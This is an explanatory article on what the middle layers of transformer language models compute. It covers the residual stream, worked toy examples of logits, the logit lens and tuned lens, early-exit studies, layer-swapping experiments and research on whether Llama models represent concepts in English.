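# The middle layers of a transformer: what they compute between input and prediction, and why they are hard to interpret

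## How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

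A transformer turns text into probabilities for the next token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position, and each layer changes it. At each position, researchers can match the first vector to an input token and the last to candidates for the next token. The vectors in between have no such direct match, although nearly all of the computation happens there. "Middle layers" loosely refers to the layers after the initial processing of the input and before the last few that finalize the output, and the boundaries vary from model to model. Researchers disagree about what these layers compute, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the parts of a transformer do.

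### From text to vectors

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models whose weights anyone can download. For each token, the model stores a row of learned numbers, 2,880 of them in both gpt-oss models. The table of these rows is the embedding matrix. When the model runs, it first replaces each token of the text with its row from this table.

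A token has the same embedding row wherever it appears. "Bank" starts as the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans, so later layers have to distinguish the two meanings. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes GPT-2 as adding a second vector at the start, which encodes the token's position in the text. The gpt-oss models leave the embedding unchanged and encode position later, in the attention step.

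The looked-up vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. This way of describing a transformer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and interpretability research has largely adopted it. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result:

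$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$. (Many papers call this an "activation".) Applying the formula at every layer shows that the last hidden state is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Information therefore stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this, which would free up room for other uses.

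### Inside a layer

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. For the word "bank" in "the river bank", the head takes the dot product of the query from "bank" with the key from each position up to and including its own, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A function called softmax then turns the rescaled scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "bank". If most of the weight falls on "river", the vector at "bank" now contains information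 from "river" that later layers can use. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, separately from the other two matrices, which determine what the head copies and in what form.

No attention head in these models can put weight on a later position, so only the last position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The model predicts the next token from the vector at that position. Earlier positions still matter a great deal, because the last one draws on them layer after layer.

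The feed-forward network multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and the resulting values are the network's neurons. Multiplying by a second matrix returns the vector to its original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this step as a kind of memory lookup. In this reading, each column of the first matrix detects some pattern in the state, and the neuron's value sets how strongly a matching row of the second matrix is added to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and feed-forward networks as often transforming that information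 or retrieving facts.

Some current models differ from this description. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 36 layers has 128 alternative feed-forward networks, and a router selects four of them for each token. DeepSeek (2026) describes a larger departure in V4-Pro, a 61-layer model with a residual stream widened fourfold. Each position carries four vectors of 7,168 numbers, which the model mixes from layer to layer. The standard equations in interpretability research still use one vector per position, which is a simplification for such a model.

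### Reading off the prediction

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size. This step, normalisation, also precedes each attention and feed-forward step in most current models. The model then multiplies the rescaled state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the state with a token's row is that token's score, its logit. Softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

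$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(h_L))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $h_L$ the last hidden state.

A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers illustrates the arithmetic. The model has no normalisation, and its last hidden state is (1, 0.5).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.51 |
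| dog | (0, 2) | 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.19 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.31 |

The state is closer in direction to the row for "sat" than to the row for "cat". The model still gives "cat" a higher probability because its row is longer, and a dot product grows with the row's length as well as with how closely the directions match. Normalising the state by its root mean square, as the gpt-oss models do, would lengthen it from (1, 0.5) to about (1.26, 0.63). The probabilities would become 0.55, 0.16 and 0.29, and the ranking would stay the same.

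Since the last state is a sum, each logit is also a sum (again without normalisation). Suppose that (1, 0.5) is the sum of an embedding (0, 1), an attention output (1, 0) and a feed-forward output (0, −0.5). The embedding alone gives logits of 0, 2 and 1, which favour "dog". Attention adds 2, 0 and 1, and the feed-forward network adds 0, −1 and −0.5, for totals of 2, 1 and 1.5, as before. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same decomposition for full-sized models, where researchers use it to measure how much each component adds to a given token's logit. It measures only direct contributions, so it can miss a middle-layer component that adds almost nothing to any logit but still changes the answer by changing what later layers compute.

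### Why the ends are readable and the middle is not

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a first-layer state contains hardly any information beyond which token is at that position, so we can read it by finding the matching row of the embedding matrix. By the last layer, we can get the prediction by multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, a fixed matrix trained for this purpose.

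The second dictionary is not simply the first run backwards. Elhage and colleagues show why with a transformer that has no layers, so it embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Because this model has access only to the current token, the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows that one. The vector for "Barack" should therefore score highly against the unembedding row for "Obama", but it has no reason to score highly against the row for "Barack". In a full model, then, the vector at a position must change somewhere between input and output from representing the current token to representing the next one.

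Neither dictionary has to apply in the middle layers. Training adjusts the model according to how well its final distribution predicts the text, so a middle layer can encode information in any form that later layers can use. The numbers in a hidden state have meaning only relative to the matrices that later act on them. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate every vector in the residual stream, rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. If we rotate everything in the toy model by a quarter circle, the state becomes (−0.5, 1) and the three rows become (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−1, 1), but the logits are still 2, 1 and 1.5. Only one matrix acts on the last state, while a state halfway up is followed by dozens of layers of matrices with nonlinear steps in between.

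The stream also has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues consider a model of 50 layers whose feed-forward networks each have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the later layers contain about as many. Everything that the first half of the model passes to the second has to fit in the stream's vectors at that layer, one for each position. Elhage and colleagues called these vectors "bottleneck activations" and expected them to be unusually hard to interpret. They also found that in larger models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for information that the layers pass to each other. Researchers can still multiply a middle state by the unembedding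 matrix, and much work starts that way, but training does not guarantee that the resulting list of words means anything.

### Features, probes, interventions and ablations

A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that stands for one property or concept, such as the text being in French. How far a state extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the field typically applies the word to any meaningful information that researchers can extract from activations. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature predict the concept and causally affect how the model expresses it, and they allow curved shapes as well as straight directions.

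A probe is a simple classifier, or a single direction, that researchers fit to detect a chosen property in hidden states. They gather states from texts with and without the property, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

An intervention changes a hidden state during a run to see how the output changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component, such as a direction or a whole layer. In the toy model, ablating the direction (1, 0) turns the state (1, 0.5) into (0, 0.5). The logits become 0, 1 and 0.5, and "dog" replaces "cat" as the top prediction, with a probability of 0.51. In a real model, researchers can remove a component by setting it to zero, to its average over other inputs, or to the value it takes on one different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing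 may push the model into states it would never normally reach, in which case the result is weak evidence about normal operation. Researchers can also add a direction, which is called steering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains what the two tests can show. If ablation destroys a behaviour, the feature was probably necessary for it under the conditions tested. If steering produces the behaviour, the feature is probably sufficient in that context, though the intervention may have bypassed the computation that would normally create it.

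### Four views and three disputes

Work with these tools has produced several accounts of what the middle layers do. In one, each layer refines a guess at the next token, which researchers can see by turning a hidden state into a ranked list of words. In another, the layers do different jobs in sequence, so the computation at 20 percent of the model's depth differs in kind from the computation at 80 percent. (Papers often give depth as a percentage, with 0 for the first layer and 100 for the last, because models differ in how many layers they have.) Some researchers liken the middle layers to a working memory that holds a few concepts in use, including intermediates, which are things the model works out on the way to an answer that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Others describe a dense mixture of features whose directions overlap because there are more features than the stream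 has dimensions. These views are partly compatible, since a model could refine a guess in some directions of the stream and use the others for something else.

The three deepest disagreements apply to all four. The first is over how much of the middle layers' content never shows up in the next-token distribution. The second is over whether a concept that researchers read in a middle layer produces the answer or merely accompanies whatever does. The third is over translating hidden states into sentences, particularly whether the descriptions from a second language model trained for this task reflect what the vector contains or are made up from what the model can infer about the prompt.

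## The view that each layer refines a guess at the next token

Each layer adds to a vector that the model finally turns into a prediction, so it is natural to read the vector at every layer as a draft of that prediction. On this view, the vector after layer 10 already encodes a rough next-token distribution, and layer 11 improves it slightly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call this iterative inference in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

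There is a mathematical reason to expect it. Let $F_j$ be the vector that layer $j$ adds, and let $E(h)$ be the error the model would make if it predicted straight from the state $h$. As long as each addition is small, the error at the last layer $L$ is roughly

$$E(h_L) \approx E(h_\ell) + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} F_j \cdot \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_{j-1}}$$

The gradient in each term points in the direction that would raise the error fastest, so training favours layers whose output points the other way. Belrose and colleagues checked this in Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models built for research. In every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.05 in size (1 would be perfect alignment), but the cosine between random vectors in a space that large rarely exceeds 0.0006. The layers therefore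 reliably improve the prediction, but nearly all of each addition lies in other directions and could serve another purpose.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read such a draft is to pretend that the remaining layers do not exist. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and gave them the treatment that the model reserves for the last one:

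$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens gives the model's actual output at the last layer, and at any earlier layer it gives what the output would be if every later layer added zero. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the assumption behind it is that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

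The assumption held up surprisingly well in GPT-2. nostalgebraist ran the largest version, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better candidates. By the middle of the model, the final choice was often near the top of the list. Even the wrong guesses tended to make sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", which the text continues with "billion", it gave "million" for a while and then a comma.

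GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the same lens could also show whether a state still resembled its input token. States almost never did, and after a single layer they looked more like the final output than like the input. Nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space". One example in the post fits this poorly. Given a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the lens ranks the word first only in the last few layers. In most layers, whatever the model used to get the answer did not look like a guess at the answer. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens probably shows only part of what the states contain.

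It also explained why the lens works. Each layer adds to the stream, so a direction stays the same unless a layer writes to it. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both push the model towards keeping the same coordinates throughout. A model that rotated its vectors at each layer could work just as well, but the lens would produce gibberish.

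### The tuned lens

Other models soon gave trouble. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, its top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned adjustment before the usual readout:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

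Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$ and its own vector $b_\ell$. The model itself stays frozen. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity, which changes nothing, and adjusts both so that the lens's distribution $q$ comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

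Applying the tuned lens at one position in every layer gives a sequence of next-token distributions, which Belrose and colleagues named the prediction trajectory. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the trajectory tended to converge smoothly on the final output, and each layer's distribution predicted real text better than that of the layer before. The tuned lens also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

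In Pythia 12B, questions that took longer to learn during training also tended to need more layers before the top answer in the trajectory stopped changing. The rank correlation between that layer and how late in training the model settled on its answer was positive on all 11 tasks with reported results, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

A lens with trainable parts might pick up patterns that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one from the model's hidden states. Directions with a large effect on the lens's output also tended to have a large effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

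### Which tokens settle early

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent case for this view in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, first posted in October 2025. They used existing tuned lenses on four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with only about a third of the time for the final prediction. By the last layer, roughly 80 percent of these common-token guesses had changed, as had nearly all of the first-layer guesses that were rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". They attribute it to early states having been through too little attention to contain much context, without which the best guess is a common word.

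The layer at which the model's final prediction first ranked top depended on the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives around layer 20. For one-token factual answers, the average was around layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama3. For the first token of a longer answer, it was around layer 25 in both. Once the model had produced that token, the rest of the answer ranked top at earlier layers. In three-token answers in Pythia, such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens averaged about layers 27, 20 and 12.

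The study also tested early exit, which means stopping at some layer and using its top guess as the output. This saves computation if the guess is right. At layer 10, the tuned lens's top token matched the full model's almost twice as often when that token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the lens showed two stages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the letters A to D rose to the top of the lens's ranking of tokens in the first half of the model, and the later layers chose among them. Gupta and colleagues then tested this without a lens, using activation patching. They copied the hidden state at the answer position while the model was classifying the sentiment of a text, and pasted it into the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an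 early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The tuned lens correctly predicted where this switch happened in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B it placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which was not one of the options, ranked among the top tokens.

The patching result is the best evidence in the study because it does not depend on how anyone decodes the state, but it only partly supports the view that each layer refines a guess. In the later layers, the state at the answer position does determine what kind of answer the model gives. In the early layers, the model can do without that state, even if it is a draft of the answer. When it was replaced with a state from a different task, the model still gave the right kind of answer, presumably because attention could fetch the options from the prompt again.

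### Early exit in newer models

If middle states were good drafts, one could skip the remaining layers for easy tokens. Newer models give mixed support to this idea.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the unembedding matrix directly to the middle layers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They counted a token as settled at the first layer whose distribution came within a fixed distance of the final layer's. In an example from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly shallow layers. Results after "+" or "=" and the answer itself settled late, but after the answer "13" had appeared once, it gradually began to settle earlier. They also measured the share of tokens in each response that settled only in the last 15 percent of layers. Responses with a larger share tended to be more accurate, with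 an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four benchmarks. This average is less precise than it looks, because each correlation comes from just five points, made by sorting responses into five groups and averaging the accuracy in each. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one mathematics benchmark, the correlation was −0.66.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, located the refinement in the second half of the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens's distribution began to approach the final one only around the middle. From about the same depth, skipping a layer at earlier positions had little effect on predictions at later positions. The second half therefore seems to work mainly on the current token, which fits the draft view, while the first half produces material that other positions use. They also found that the model did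 not use more layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that needed more steps. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who conclude that models use more depth for more complex predictions, but the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues tracked when a token reached the top of the ranking, while Csordás, Manning and Potts measured how much each layer influenced later computation, so a noun can take longer to settle than "the" even if a hard problem uses no more layers than an easy one.

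The practical results are worse for the view. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let their early-exit procedure compare each middle layer's output with the final output and stop once the two were similar enough. A real system would not have this advantage, because it would not have computed the final output yet. They then looked for the most layers the procedure could skip while losing no more than about five points of accuracy.

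| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Apart from gpt-oss-20b, the models released after Llama2 could skip almost no layers. In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, similarity to the final output stayed fairly low through most layers and rose sharply near the end. Training seems to cause this pattern. Early in Pythia 12B's training, similarity rose linearly across the layers, but by the end of training it was low and nearly flat in the middle layers. Within a model family, larger versions usually scored better on the study's measure of suitability for early exit.

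These numbers have two possible explanations. The middle layers of newer models may contain no usable guess at the next token, or they may contain one in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. Wei and colleagues would have missed a guess in such a form because they applied the matrix directly to the middle states.

### When the coordinates change

The toy model from the previous section shows how a readable answer can look like a different one. Its unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "sat". Suppose that the state at some middle layer is (−0.5, 1), and that the later layers together turn any state (x, y) into (y, −x), a quarter turn. The last state is then (1, 0.5), and the model predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.51. If we apply the logit lens to the middle state, we get something else:

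| Token | Logit from the middle state | Logit lens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −1 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| dog | 0 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| sat | 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The lens gives "dog" at 0.79, even though the middle state already contains all the information the later layers need to reach "cat". The lens fails because it measures the state against directions that apply only after the turn. The later layers can produce this turn by adding to the stream, and here they add (1.5, −0.5).

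Real models do something similar, though less neatly. Belrose and colleagues compared how hidden states vary at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the pattern of variation differs more between layers that are further apart. A tuned-lens adjustment fitted at one layer worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, but worse on layers where the pattern had changed more. They attribute much of the trouble with the logit lens to this change, along with two other problems. A few dimensions with very large values appear and disappear between layers, and later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution over many texts differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two separate models, differ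 by 0.0068 bits.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) later measured how far the directions of 17 concepts rotate in 29 models, comparing each direction at the start and end of the range of layers where the concept takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, whereas an unchanged direction would have scored about 0.97 after allowing for noise in the estimate. The exact figure depends on how the ranges are chosen, because shorter ones leave less room for rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites further measurements in which rotation dominates the early layers and fades in the late ones, which is consistent with the logit lens working best near the end.

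The tuned lens repairs the toy case completely. With the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $b$ = 0, it turns (−0.5, 1) into (1, 0.5) and gives "cat" at 0.51. Training would find this matrix, because it makes the lens match the final distribution on every input. The vector $b_\ell$ similarly makes up for whatever the later layers add on average.

The failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo do not refute the draft view, but they make it harder to state. If a state counts as a draft whenever some later transformation turns it into the answer, then every state is a draft, because the later layers are such a transformation. The claim is meaningful only if the transformation must be simple, like the tuned lens's linear map, and must recover a guess already present in the state rather than create one.

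### Skipping ahead to the output

The tuned lens often produces a guess at the next token from a middle layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test prompt whose answer is "red", which the model reaches through the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before about 58 percent depth, then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens, a later method that reads a state by its average effect on the output, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent depth onward. "Mars" appeared lower on its list at some layers, but the predicted output ranked above it.

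The same happened in a larger test. The researchers assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediates and checked how often each lens ranked the intermediate near the top at any layer. The tuned lens did worst of the three, and it recovered almost none of the intermediates in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Yet at every depth it was the best at predicting the model's output, which is what it is trained to do.

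The fault lies in the training objective. Suppose that the model will end up giving "red" a probability of 0.9 and "Mars" 0.01, with 0.09 for everything else, and that the middle state contains a strong "Mars" feature and nothing yet about "red". A lens that reported the state's content might give "Mars" 0.6, "red" 0.3 and the rest 0.1. Its KL divergence from the final distribution would be

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.6} + 0.09 \ln\frac{0.09}{0.1} \approx 0.94$$

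A lens that gave the model's final probabilities would have an error of 0. If states with the "Mars" feature and a feature for colour questions usually lead to "red", training can lower the error by mapping that combination onto the direction for "red". The lens then outputs "red" at a layer where the model has only the features it will use to compute it. The same can happen with any regression from middle states to final outputs, because training rewards whatever predicts the output and penalises naming an intermediate that the output leaves out. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that the tuned lens is built to show what a model is likely to predict, which may obscure the steps by which it gets there.

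This weakens two of the arguments for the draft view. The causal test by Belrose and colleagues showed that the tuned lens relies on directions that the model also uses. But erasing "Mars" would change the answer of both the lens and the model whether "Mars" was a draft of the answer or an ingredient in computing it, so the test doesn't distinguish the two. The smooth trajectory also doesn't show that earlier states contained guesses. Each layer's lens is trained separately to approximate the final output, and a linear map will usually do this better from later states because they need less further processing.

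An even simpler possible explanation for the common words in the earliest layers is that they come from the tuned lens, not from a guess by the model. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and that nearly all of the difference between its readings and the logit lens's came from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. If a lens had to give the same distribution for every input, it would achieve the lowest average KL divergence by giving the average of the model's final distributions, which favours common words.

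Gupta and colleagues concluded that their lenses were not biased. They retrained one after cutting the influence of "the" on the training error by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still very often the top guess in early layers. They also showed that the average probability the lens gave each token matched the final layer's average. Neither check rules out bias, because a fixed vector that raises common words as a group could raise "the" along with them, and a lens that ignored its input altogether would pass the second check. They also argue that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer, but a lens could rely less on a fixed guess once the states contain more information about the output. Some evidence supports them, since a completely fixed guess would always rank the same token first, and in Pythia up to a quarter of the first-layer guesses fell outside the ten most common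 tokens. But a fixed guess would also make function words appear to settle early, because that guess is so often a function word.

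## The view that layers do different jobs in sequence

If layers do different jobs, rather than all improving a guess in the same way, removing some should hurt predictions much more than removing others, and measurements of what layers do should change with depth. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for both patterns in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that transformers work in four stages.

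### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested four trained GPT-2 models and four trained Pythia models by either skipping a layer, so that its input passed unchanged to the next, or swapping the order of two neighbouring layers. They did this throughout the depth of each model, without retraining it. Between 72 and 95 percent of the top predictions on ordinary text stayed the same.

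Changes at the two ends of the model did the most damage. Skipping or moving the first layer ruined every model's next-token predictions, spreading the probability over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding because it converts a token's row into the form that all later layers use.

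In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, and the algebra of the residual stream suggests why. Let $F_1(h)$ and $F_2(h)$ be the vectors that two neighbouring layers add when they receive the state $h$. In the normal order, the state after both layers is

$$h + F_1(h) + F_2(h + F_1(h))$$

Deleting the first layer leaves $h + F_2(h)$, so its whole contribution is gone. Swapping the layers gives $h + F_2(h) + F_1(h + F_2(h))$, in which both still contribute. If the additions are small, the normal result minus the swapped one is roughly

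$$J_2 F_1(h) - J_1 F_2(h)$$

where the matrix $J_i$ describes how layer $i$'s output responds to small changes in its input. The difference is zero if neither layer responds to what the other adds. Cheap swaps therefore suggest that neighbouring middle layers work largely side by side, but they don't suggest that those layers do nothing.

A mistake in the first layer affects every layer after it, so removing that layer would badly damage the model even if all layers did similar work. The damage from removing the first or last layers therefore doesn't prove that layers do different jobs in sequence either. The case for stages depends more on what changes in the layers between them.

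### Four stages

A tokeniser splits a word such as "shenanigans" into pieces, and the model has to put them back together. Lad and colleagues call this first stage detokenization. To find it, they measured how much attention each position gives to the few positions just before it. Heads in early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and the preference faded with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, but did not show this pattern on tokens that did not form a word.

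In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features that depend on context. The evidence is a probe that judges whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. In the layers where the probe did well, the logit lens still gave a spread-out distribution, so the model seemed to represent the meaning before it had a confident prediction. But the model may already have had a prediction that the logit lens could not decode.

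Around the midpoint, the logit lens's distribution starts to approach the final one. Lad and colleagues attribute this third stage, prediction ensembling, to feed-forward neurons that each raise the scores of a particular set of tokens. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every token's logit, so we can use this product to find such neurons. A "prediction neuron" greatly raises the logits of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. These neurons appear around the middle and are most common at about 85 percent depth. The lens's distribution approaches the final one fastest where their number rises.

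The word "ensembling" refers to a test on GPT-2 XL in which probes had to predict, from the activity of 32 neurons, whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used groups of neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. However, the probes had an easier task than the model because they only had to answer one yes-or-no question.

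In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The feed-forward networks' outputs also grow. Lad and colleagues tested the idea by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the final distribution more concentrated than in the unmodified model. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent depth also improved benchmark scores.

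The boundaries between stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues note that several stages can occur in one layer, and that the stages describe averages, which individual tokens may not follow. (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead divides the layers of Claude models into three regions.) The last two stages also fit the draft view, since they refine a guess in the second half of the model. The two views differ on the second stage, where the states come to represent more about the text without getting visibly closer to the next token.

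### Whether the middle layers work in English

Different languages have different words for the same concept, so researchers can separate a concept from the token that expresses it. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90 percent English. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word in another language. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves its translation blank. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output from earlier layers.

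In Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, they found three phases on the translation task:

| Layers | Spread of the lens's distribution (entropy) | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

The highest possible entropy for this vocabulary is about 15 bits, so the lens's distribution in the first phase is close to uniform. Token energy, $E$, measures how closely a state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows line up with each other:

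$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

where $u_t$ is the row for token $t$. In the second phase, the lens confidently gives "flower" although token energy is low, which means that most of the state lies in directions with little effect on any logit. Wendler and colleagues therefore doubt that Llama-2 translates the text into English and works on the translation. They propose that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. The last layers then turn the concept into a word of the required language and discard what the next token does not need.

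The first phase is the least certain of the three, because the logit lens also gives a nearly uniform distribution when it fails. The later change from English to Chinese is harder to explain as a failure of the lens, since the lens gives a correct word in both languages.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether directions for English words affect a Chinese answer. The prompt asked, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small", and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers then swapped the state's components along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with its components along those for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest unchanged. The answer changed to 长 ("long"). The word "Chinese" also appeared in the J-lens readings,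 which fits the idea that the model represents the concept and the output language separately, though the experiment is a single worked example.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised two doubts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The first is that the directions for "big" in English and Chinese are probably similar, differing mainly by a component for the language. The second is that the unembedding rows for English tokens may be longer, perhaps because those tokens are more common. Longer rows make logits vary more, so English words would be over-represented at the top of any ranked list.

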